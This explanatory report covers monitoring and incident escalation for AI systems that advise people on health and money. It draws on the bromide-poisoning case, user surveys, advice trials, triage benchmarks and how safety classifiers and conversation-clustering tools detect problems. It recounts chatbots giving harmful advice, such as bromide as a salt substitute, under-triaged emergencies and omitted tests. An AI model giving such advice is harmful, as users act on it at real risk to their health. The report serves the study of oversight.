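# Monitoring and incident escalation for AI systems that advise individuals

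## What are advisory AI systems, and what does watching them after release mean?

Advisory AI systems recommend a choice to a person, who then decides and acts. People consult them about whether a rash needs a doctor, where to put their savings, whether to contest an eviction and whom to vote for. *Post-deployment surveillance* means systematically collecting and analysing evidence about a system's effects after its release. Medicines regulators also use "surveillance" to mean watching a product for harm, although with a chatbot that can involve reading what its users wrote. Evidence helps only if someone acts on it, so surveillance is paired with *escalation*, which means handing a worrying conversation, or proof of a faulty product, to a person or body that can respond.

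### Advice, decisions and reference information

Advice from an AI system does good or harm through the actions of the person who receives it. That person may misread the advice, weigh it against a friend's opinion, and act days later, at home or in a brokerage account, where the system's maker cannot see what happens. By contrast, when a bank's system automatically refuses a loan, the applicant has no choice to make, and the bank has a record of the refusal with a date and a name.

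Reference information, such as a dosage table or a leaflet on pension rules, differs from advice because it is the same for everyone and recommends nothing to anyone in particular. Chatbots blur this distinction, because a statement about chemistry can become dietary advice if the person asking is deciding what to eat.

Some advisory systems are licensed tools built for one purpose, such as a robo-adviser, which proposes an investment portfolio from a customer's answers to a questionnaire, or a symptom checker, which suggests how urgently someone needs care. Others are chatbots inside a bank's app or a clinic's website. These often involve both a *provider*, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and a *deployer*, a separate company that uses it in its own service. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop,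 2024) traces which company holds which data in such arrangements. The company that builds the application receives the usage data. The company that hosts the model also receives this data, but its customers expect it not to look. A bank may therefore know what a customer did with their money after getting advice, while the model's provider knows how the model behaves for other companies' customers.

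The third form is the *general-purpose chatbot*, a conversational AI sold for many uses and not designed or licensed for one kind of advice. ChatGPT is the best-known example. OpenAI develops the model, hosts it and runs the application, so one company holds all the conversations, but it sees little of what users do afterwards.

These differences matter in law because of the *regulatory perimeter*, the boundary between activities a regulator supervises and those it does not. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its supervision, while a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside. Scottish Widows, a pension company with an interest in the question, stresses in its publicity piece *Expert-backed AI earns pension savers' trust* (2026) that AI tools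 under FCA regulation carry formal consumer protections. Many users do not know whether the tools they use are regulated. In the FCA survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it, 44 percent wrongly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, and 32 percent wrongly expected access to compensation or the ombudsman if the advice turned out badly.

### How many people ask

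*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, found that 34 percent use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15 percent use them to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is advice in the strictest sense. KFF, a health policy research organisation, put use over the past year at 32 percent in its poll *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that 51 percent of adults did not use chatbots at all in February, so roughly two-thirds of chatbot users now use them for health.

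Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, found a lower share, 25 percent, in a Gallup survey at the end of 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 14 percent said that the answer led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider, and 11 percent said that an AI had recommended something they believed unsafe. The survey projects that 14 million people skipped a visit, but 14 percent of a quarter of American adults is about nine million, so the percentage is safer to use than the total. The most common source was a general conversational system such as ChatGPT (61 percent), followed by the AI summaries in web searches (55 percent).

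The companies' own counts are larger. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that over 5 percent of all ChatGPT messages were about health and that more than 40 million people asked health questions every day. By July, more than 300 million people were asking them each week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). These totals include questions about everything from lab results to exercise routines.

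Estimates of how many people use AI for financial guidance depend heavily on the question asked. Gallup, working with the investment firm Edward Jones, found that 18 percent of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year got some from AI tools. About three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so the share of all adults is closer to 14 percent. The share who trust AI "a great deal" on managing money is much lower, at 3 percent, according to The Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help but Few Trust It* (2026), which reports on the same poll of 5,075 people. In Britain, a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group study found that 56 percent of adults used AI for their finances, according to TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI*, but the study's question covered budgeting, saving and looking up anything about money.

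Surveillance requires a *denominator*, the number of people or conversations exposed, to turn a count of harms into a rate. National surveys supply only a rough denominator, because the useful one is the narrower count of people who asked a particular kind of question and got a particular kind of answer.

### The man who replaced his table salt

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, described a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He mentioned no medicines or supplements. His blood appeared to contain far too much chloride, but only because high levels of bromide register as chloride on the laboratory's usual test. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric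 hold and gave him an antipsychotic. After consulting poison control, the doctors settled on a diagnosis of bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, while the top of the normal range is 7.3.

He explained what he had done only as his condition improved. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that the literature dealt only with cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, and decided on a personal experiment to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, where he read that bromide can replace chloride, then bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable at a check two weeks after discharge.

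The doctors never had the log of the man's conversation, but they inferred from the timeline that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. Nobody has established what he typed, whether he mentioned food, or whether the answer carried a warning. The doctors suspected that the answer concerned some other use of bromide, such as cleaning. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Their test makes the man's account plausible, but it cannot show what he read.

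That distinction has already been lost in the public record. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case as *ChatGPT Reportedly Suggests Sodium Bromide as Chloride Substitute*. The summary says ChatGPT "allegedly suggested bromide as a chloride substitute without safety warnings", but the missing warning comes from the doctors' test, not the original answer. An automatic classifier also filed the case under false or misleading information. If the original answer was about cleaning, it may have been true, and the fault lay in giving it without asking what the substitute was for.

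The case counts as an *incident*, an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, directly or indirectly. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, trace that wording to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and note that reporting laws use narrower categories. The word "indirectly" brings advice under the definition, since harm from advice always passes through the user's own act. If the man had looked up sodium bromide and decided not to eat it, the same answer would have been a *near miss*, an event that almost caused harm and reveals a fault that could cause it later. The AI Incident Database's definition of an incident includes near misses, but the OECD's does not.

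### Why testing before release is not enough

OpenAI tests its models on health questions and describes working with hundreds of physicians who help write realistic scenarios and detailed scoring guides. But somebody has to think of each scenario first, and they could easily miss a man who wants to eliminate chloride but keep salting his food. Stein and colleagues argue that information gathered before release cannot fully predict risks, because risks come from real use and from the way systems interact with people. OpenAI's trial of a dedicated health feature is a mild example. Among people with access, more than 70 percent of health conversations took place outside the feature, often in the middle of something else, such as planning meals, so a team monitoring only that feature would have missed most of the health advice.

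Test results also come from a particular version of a system. By July 2026 ChatGPT was running GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones, both several generations newer than any model the man could have used. A bad answer from ChatGPT 3.5 is weak evidence about those models, as their good scores will be about their successors. Connecting new tools can also change a system's behavior in ways that are hard to predict, even if the model stays the same.

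Long conversations add to the difficulty because, as Eichenberger and colleagues point out, each response builds on what the user has already typed. A single test question shows only how the model responds at the start of a conversation. The man may have reached the subject of bromide after an hour of discussing the harms of salt, and the model's answer at that point could have differed from the one his doctors got.

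Harm from advice can also take time to appear. The man ate sodium bromide for three months before anyone examined him, and the damage showed up in a hospital laboratory with no connection to OpenAI. Testing before release can score an answer, but it can't observe what happens to the user in the months afterward.

### The surveillance cycle

Surveillance is a loop: detect a problem, sort it by severity, escalate it, investigate, correct the product, and check that the correction worked. In the bromide case, almost every step depended on information held by someone who could not use it alone.

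**Detection.** The hospital that treated the poisoning never saw the conversation, and OpenAI, which presumably had a record of it, had no way of knowing about the hospitalization. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers screen what passes through their systems with layers of automated classifiers, some running in real time and others checking logs later. These classifiers look for harmful content, but a question about substitutes for chloride looks like an ordinary chemistry question. The same review cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Those incidents arose inside the services, where automated monitors can detect the most, so the share that depends on people reporting it is probably much higher for harm in a user's home. In this case, detection depended on the patient recovering from psychosis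 enough to mention ChatGPT.

A *signal* is a pattern in reports or data that suggests a product may cause harm and needs investigation, so one case is not enough. Near misses could help reveal such a pattern early, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI.

The doctors could judge how badly one man had suffered, but only OpenAI could count how many other people had asked about replacing chloride and received bromide as an answer. Sorting incidents by severity requires both facts, along with a *tolerance*, a level of harm set in advance that triggers action when exceeded. Without a tolerance, one person could consider a single poisoning among hundreds of millions of users a scandal while another considers it negligible.

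**Escalation** refers to two separate processes. *Case escalation* passes one user's situation to a human reviewer, a relative, a professional or an authority. Help has to reach that user, often quickly, and the process succeeds if the user comes to less harm. *Incident escalation* passes evidence of a product's failure to management, a regulator or the public. It usually doesn't need the user's name, it can take longer, and it succeeds if the product changes.

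Case escalation could have happened during the conversation, if ChatGPT had asked what the substitute was for and referred the man to a doctor. Instead, he went to hospital on his own initiative, for the wrong reason. Incident escalation happened through a medical journal. The AI Incident Database places his hospital stay in 2024 and the publication on 5 August 2025, so at least seven months passed between them. The doctors' report mentions no notice to OpenAI or to any regulator. A company could also address the incident without helping the individuals affected, if it found the fault in its logs and repaired the model but never contacted the people still eating sodium bromide.

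**Investigation.** An investigator would want the log, the exact model version, and any stored information about the user that shaped the answer. OpenAI was best placed to supply these. The man might have been able to supply the log himself, since users can normally open their own chat history, but the case report does not explain why the doctors lacked it. Instead, the doctors put their own question to one of the two versions he might have used. Keeping fuller records would make investigations easier but reduce users' privacy, a problem that Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved in the field.

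**Correction.** Only OpenAI could change ChatGPT. When a reporter asked about the case for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which say its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI's safety teams work to reduce risks and train the products to suggest professional advice, but did not mention investigating this answer or making a specific fix. When Live Science published *Diagnostic dilemma*, a later article on the case, it was again waiting for a comment. OpenAI may have fixed the answer without announcing it, but outsiders cannot tell.

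**Checking.** Bromide is an example of a completed monitoring loop. In the early twentieth century, doctors thought bromism contributed to as many as 8 percent of psychiatric admissions. The US Food and Drug Administration eliminated the use of bromide between 1975 and 1989, and cases fell dramatically. The regulator could remove the product, and hospitals could count cases before and after. With ChatGPT, anyone can check the answer by asking a newer model the same question. OpenAI also reports that every GPT-5.6 model outscored GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of AI performance on difficult health tasks. Checking whether fewer people are harmed would require a count of injuries linked to advice and a denominator to calculate a rate.

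The whole loop also needs an event to start it. Some harm from advice will be a *standing condition*, meaning continuing harm spread over many users, with no single event that marks its start or end. Suppose a chatbot is slightly too reassuring about symptoms, so some users skip visits to the doctor. Some of those visits would have been unnecessary and others would have caught a disease early, but no hospital would see an unusual case and no user would have a reason to complain. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether harm from one model that spreads across many people should count as one incident or thousands.

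## Do people follow AI advice, and does it harm them?

A chatbot that is slightly too reassuring injures people only if its answers are wrong, users act differently because of them, and those users end up worse off. Each condition needs a different kind of study. Researchers can give a model test cases and count its errors. To see whether its advice changes decisions, they can give some volunteers a chatbot and others something else, then compare what the two groups decide. To find injuries, they have to follow people up, which takes longer and needs far more participants. The choice of comparison matters too, because people without a chatbot would still seek advice elsewhere, such as from a search engine, a friend or a nurse.

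### Acting on personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, 2,302 British adults talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular consumer models. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth, the control group, talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, against 59.5 percent of the control group.

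Discussing a personal problem accounts for only 16 percentage points of the three-quarters who followed the advice. GPT-4o also gave the hobby group suggestions, about two for every five exchanges, and most people followed those too. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether people follow a chatbot more readily than they would follow a friend.

People did not seem to be more careful when the stakes were higher. They followed advice with serious or hard-to-reverse consequences more than 60 percent of the time, about as often as trivial advice. Among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62 percent followed it. These are correlations, and most of the problems were fairly minor, so they are weak evidence of how someone in a crisis would act. The researchers randomised whether the model had a participant's personal details, and giving it those details raised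 the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation has much more information about a person than the model got from the questionnaire answers in this trial.

The advice had no lasting effect on well-being. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly worse than the hobby group on a measure that combined several questionnaires, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Between 6 and 8 percent of participants got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, and the rate was much the same among people who had talked about hobbies. Without that control group, the decline could have looked like harm from AI advice.

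In the trial, a second model checked every reply and replaced any that looked harmful before the participant saw it, so the results cannot show how often an ordinary chatbot harms people. Luettgau and colleagues later reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09 percent of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people, or just under 1 percent, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Instructing GPT-4o to emphasise safety did not reduce the rate. Even experts found harmful advice hard to define, and agreement among the clinicians, coaches and counsellors whose ratings trained the filter was only slight to fair.

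The trial also relied on what people said they had done. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) instead had people make a decision about real money. Of its 600 participants, 150 served as advisers and the other 450 were entered in a lottery for £97. Each entrant decided how to split any winnings between themselves and a malaria charity, after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, a human adviser or nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money.

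These results may be compatible. Many people already have firm views about giving to charity, while someone who asks about back pain or a difficult manager is looking for something to try. People also pay some attention to the reasons given for advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification.

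There is also some evidence of benefit. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot reported feeling happier afterwards than people who wrote about the same topics in a journal. The study measured happiness in the moment, which may not last. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people felt a similar lift after the hobby conversations, but it faded within three weeks.

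### A model alone and a model with a person

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured what a model knows separately from what people get out of using it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right next step for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

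When the models were given the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right step in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right step about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Using a chatbot made no measurable difference to where people decided to seek care, and made them less likely to identify what might be wrong.

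Much of the loss happened during the conversation, before anyone gave a final answer:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Named one while talking to a volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In 16 of 30 sampled transcripts, the volunteer began by giving only part of the relevant information. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which only a third were right, and volunteers were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones. Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

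Neither of the usual substitutes for testing with people, exam questions and simulated users, would have predicted this. The models did well on medical exam questions about the same conditions, sometimes scoring above 80 percent where their users scored below 20. When Bean and colleagues replaced the volunteers with a model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

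The volunteers were healthy and worked from a script. A person in real pain might describe it better, or might panic and leave more out. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but left open whether people using them would do any better.

### How doctors score potential harm

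*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests how much harm an answer could do if someone followed it exactly. Its 100 cases come from messages that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, with details altered to protect patients. For each case, three physicians independently rated a list of possible actions from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three gave the action the most extreme rating. Across all cases, 29 physicians rated 4,249 actions.

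In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, recommended giving the next dose more slowly and with extra medication, which could have caused a worse reaction.

The version revised in July 2026 focuses on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) identifies the four tools as LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health. The general models included GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Doximity also lists GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The share of cases in which a system's answers could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent. AMBOSS, which sells LiSA, reports that LiSA had the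 lowest rate. Wu and colleagues found that the clinical tools as a group did better than the general models, with no statistically significant differences among the four tools.

More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as a test the answer never mentioned. A layperson has little chance of noticing a missing recommendation. Software that scans conversations for dangerous statements would miss it too, because every sentence in the answer may be true. Some of these omissions may reflect strict grading, though. The grading software often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up appointments.

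As a baseline, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser that recommends doing nothing, which carried a potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases. Every model did better. Going without advice has risks too, but most patients have some alternative to doing nothing. The study's percentages measure potential harm from answers to difficult cases written up by doctors. Nobody acted on those answers, so the percentages aren't injury rates.

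Doctors had some of the same trouble using the models as Bean's volunteers. Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians six cases each: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. Physicians who used the AI averaged fewer than two exchanges per case and often left out good suggestions it made. If they had added every suggestion to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the model did. Medical training does not seem to be enough to ensure that people use the good suggestions a model gives them.

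### Recognising an emergency

Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its advice on how urgently people should seek care. The researchers wrote 60 scenarios and ran each in 16 variations, for example with a friend playing down the symptoms or the patient having no insurance. Three physicians had agreed how urgent each case was. In 51.6 percent of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians did. It dealt well with strokes and severe allergic reactions, but according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, it directed patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

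ChatGPT Health was supposed to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the crisis-line alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described how they planned to hurt themselves.

The 51.6 percent figure comes from an unusually restrictive test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that the instructions required ChatGPT Health to answer with a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. The critique also reports that, in models whose internals researchers can inspect, features related to medicine are active while the model processes the case but inactive when it produces the letter. This could help explain an asthma case in which ChatGPT Health mentioned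 early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but recommended waiting.

A real user could have answered questions, which might have prevented some of the errors. But the scenarios were clearer and more complete than many of the messages Bean's volunteers wrote, so ordinary use could be worse in other ways. The test is good evidence that the product could fail in this way but weak evidence of how often it failed its users.

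Later tests produced much lower rates, although with different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, compared three models on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 responses to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

A model can miss fewer emergencies by sending more people to hospital. On a benchmark developed by the health company Cortico, the six best models, all from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, missed 1.9 to 2.5 percent of serious cases. They also treated 27 to 29 percent of harmless cases as more urgent than they were. Suppose that five in every hundred people who ask about a symptom are seriously ill. A model with those error rates would flag nearly all five, along with about 27 people who did not need urgent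 care. Anyone who sets a limit on missed emergencies therefore also needs to set one on false alarms.

People make triage mistakes too. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared urgency ratings by nurses and chatbots with those of physicians for about 1,500 children. Nurses matched the physicians 53.1 percent of the time, ChatGPT 4o 76.1 percent and Grok 3 47.0 percent. Agreement with a physician does not guarantee a good outcome for the child, but these figures suggest that a chatbot error does not by itself prove people would be safer without a chatbot.

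### Advice about money

Bad financial advice is harder to recognise, because an unsuitable investment can do well for years. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) compared an AI adviser that tailored its recommendations to each investor with one that did not. People made better decisions with the tailored adviser when it had accurate information about their preferences, but they could not tell which adviser was better. A company that relied on customer ratings or complaints could easily miss that one adviser was worse.

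The advice can also change with the model. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment in which South Koreans divided a pension among eleven products, GPT-4 Turbo recommended riskier portfolios than GPT-4o. Someone who asked the same question before and after an update could have received very different retirement plans, with no obvious error in either. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) cites a finding by Fedyk and colleagues that language models' investment preferences resemble those of younger people with high incomes, so some savers may get advice that doesn't suit them. The same paper notes that robo-advisers can improve people's financial decisions, so a saver who would otherwise have no adviser could still benefit.

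Researchers use simulations to study long-term saving because no experiment can follow savers for fifty years. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote their own requests for advice to GPT-5.2, GPT 5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers simulated the outcomes of following the answers from age 22 to 89, then did the same for carefully written requests that included full financial details. Using people's own words avoids one weakness of tests written by experts. But the simulated savers follow the advice every year, while real people may ignore it or stop following it when the market falls.

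### Real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice on real patients. A hundred patients at a Boston clinic typed their symptoms to AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every conversation by video, ready to stop it if the patient seemed at risk, and corrected any mistakes with the patient afterwards.

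None of the physicians had to stop a conversation, but they spoke to the patient themselves three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had mistaken a past operation for a future one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 analysed cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 55. Physicians who did not know which treatment plans came from AMIE rated its plans about as safe as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. AMIE's plans were for research only, and neither patients nor their doctors saw them.

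The diagnostic result may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. The patients' doctors received its list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, and in 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis. If the list influenced a doctor's conclusion, AMIE would have been scored partly against its own suggestions. The study also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, where poor advice could be especially dangerous. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients fared better or worse than they would have without AMIE.

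None of the study's 100 conversations needed stopping, but this doesn't rule out a rate as high as 3 percent, because at that rate there would still be roughly a 5 percent chance of seeing none in a hundred. Researchers would need to follow about 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one user in 10,000. A harm that rare would still affect 30,000 of the 300 million weekly health users that OpenAI reports. Doctors can find such cases by starting with the injured patient, as they did with the man who ate bromide and as Danish researchers did by searching psychiatric records. But patient records alone don't show how many people used the AI, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

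## What can a company see in its own records?

A company that runs a chatbot knows how many people used it, which patient records don't show, and has both their messages and the chatbot's replies. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a rising count of harms could mean that a product is getting more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that more people are reporting what happened to them. Outsiders struggle to separate these explanations because companies publish little about use. The company can divide the number of harms by its own usage figures, but it rarely knows how many harms occurred because users act on the advice outside the chatbot.

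*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites 2025 figures showing that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use, and only 9 percent of small firms do. Most of the methods described below come from OpenAI and from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, and a clinic or small broker with an AI assistant on its website may have none of them.

### Screening messages as they arrive

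Providers first monitor a conversation as it happens, by running fast *classifiers* on both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as acceptable or harmful. Sidhu and colleagues describe the later steps. Flagged conversations go to slower classifiers, which can use more computing power because nobody is waiting for an answer. Other software searches the stored logs at intervals for failures that the live classifiers missed. People then have to check the alerts.

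Only live monitoring can change an answer before the user reads it. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that switches to a more careful model when a conversation turns to a sensitive or emotional topic. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that the system routes each message separately and that the switch is temporary. Alerting relatives or the police is a separate decision for the company.

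This kind of screening works better for detecting distress than for detecting bad advice. People thinking about suicide often write something that shows it. But a reply recommending the wrong dose looks much like one recommending the right dose, and a classifier can tell them apart only if it has the medical knowledge the chatbot lacked. Omissions like those in Wu and colleagues' medical cases are even harder to detect.

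### Rare harm and false alarms

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when the thing it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations and gives harmful advice in 1 of every 10,000. Suppose also that a classifier flags 90 percent of the harmful conversations (its *sensitivity*) and correctly passes 99 percent of the harmless ones (its *specificity*).

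| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| No harmful advice | 999,900 | 98,990,100 | 99,990,000 |
| All conversations | 1,008,900 | 98,991,100 | 100,000,000 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is genuine. The largest chatbots may have 100 million conversations in a day. At that volume, reading a day's flags would take about 84,000 hours at five minutes each, so the company would need more than 10,000 full-time reviewers to keep up.

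This is why providers run a second classifier on the conversations the first one flags. If the second were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would keep 8,100 of the harmful conversations and only about 10,000 of the false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be real. The two stages together would miss 1,900 harmful conversations, compared with 1,000 for the first alone. In practice the second classifier would probably do worse, because language models tend to misclassify the same conversations.

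A company that measured harm by counting flags would also get the rate badly wrong. In the example, the classifier flags 1 percent of conversations, a hundred times the true rate of harm. To estimate how common harm is, the company needs people to review a random sample of all conversations, flagged or not.

A random sample of conversations can miss rare harms, as the AMIE study's 100 conversations could. The *rule of three* estimates how common harm could still be when a sample contains none. If harm occurs in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of finding none in *n* random conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no harm, the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A rate just under that limit would still mean almost 100,000 harmful conversations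 in 100 million.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every harmful answer. If they notice only half of them, 3,000 clean conversations rule out a rate of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. This is a serious problem for advice because the experts in Luettgau and colleagues' trial often disagreed about which replies were harmful.

Random review is even less useful for finding what a classifier misses. In the example, the 1,000 missed cases are spread among 99 million unflagged conversations, or about one in 99,000. Reviewers who read 3,000 of those conversations would have a 97 percent chance of finding none of the missed cases, and might wrongly conclude that the classifier had caught everything.

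### OpenAI's counts of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October of that year, gives estimates for three kinds of distress:

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide: explicit signs of potential planning or intent (users); explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
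| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so the first row represents roughly 560,000 people a week, and each of the other two about 1.2 million. Adding the rows would count some people twice, because one person can show signs of more than one problem.

OpenAI warns that these estimates could change significantly as its methods improve, and says it must accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. Small errors matter at rates this low. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce an estimate of 0.1 percent even if nobody had psychosis or mania. OpenAI did not publish error rates for these estimates, so outsiders can't tell how far off they might be.

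The percentages describe the state of the users and don't measure the effect of the advice. Someone may have been suicidal before opening ChatGPT and received good help there. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 percent in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, 65 percent in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80 percent in those about emotional reliance. It didn't give the rates before the update for everyday use, so readers can't work out how many poor replies people still receive.

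OpenAI gave absolute scores for more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The updated model met OpenAI's standards in 92 percent of them, compared with 27 percent for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail them, so the previous version's failure rate in ordinary use would have been much lower than 73 percent. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, so whether a reply meets the standards is partly a matter of judgment.

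### Grouping conversations by topic

A classifier, like a test before release, can check only for problems that somebody has already thought of. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to find uses and risks it had not anticipated, without having staff read the conversations.

Clio first has a model briefly describe each conversation, for example by its topic, leaving out private details. It then converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups the descriptions whose numbers are close. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary. Finally, Clio sorts the groups into broader categories, and analysts explore them on a map. An analyst might start with "writing" and zoom in until they reach a large group of people producing formulaic text for search engines.

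Clio has privacy protections at four points. The model that describes each conversation has instructions to omit private information, and so does the model that summarises each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model then reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private details.

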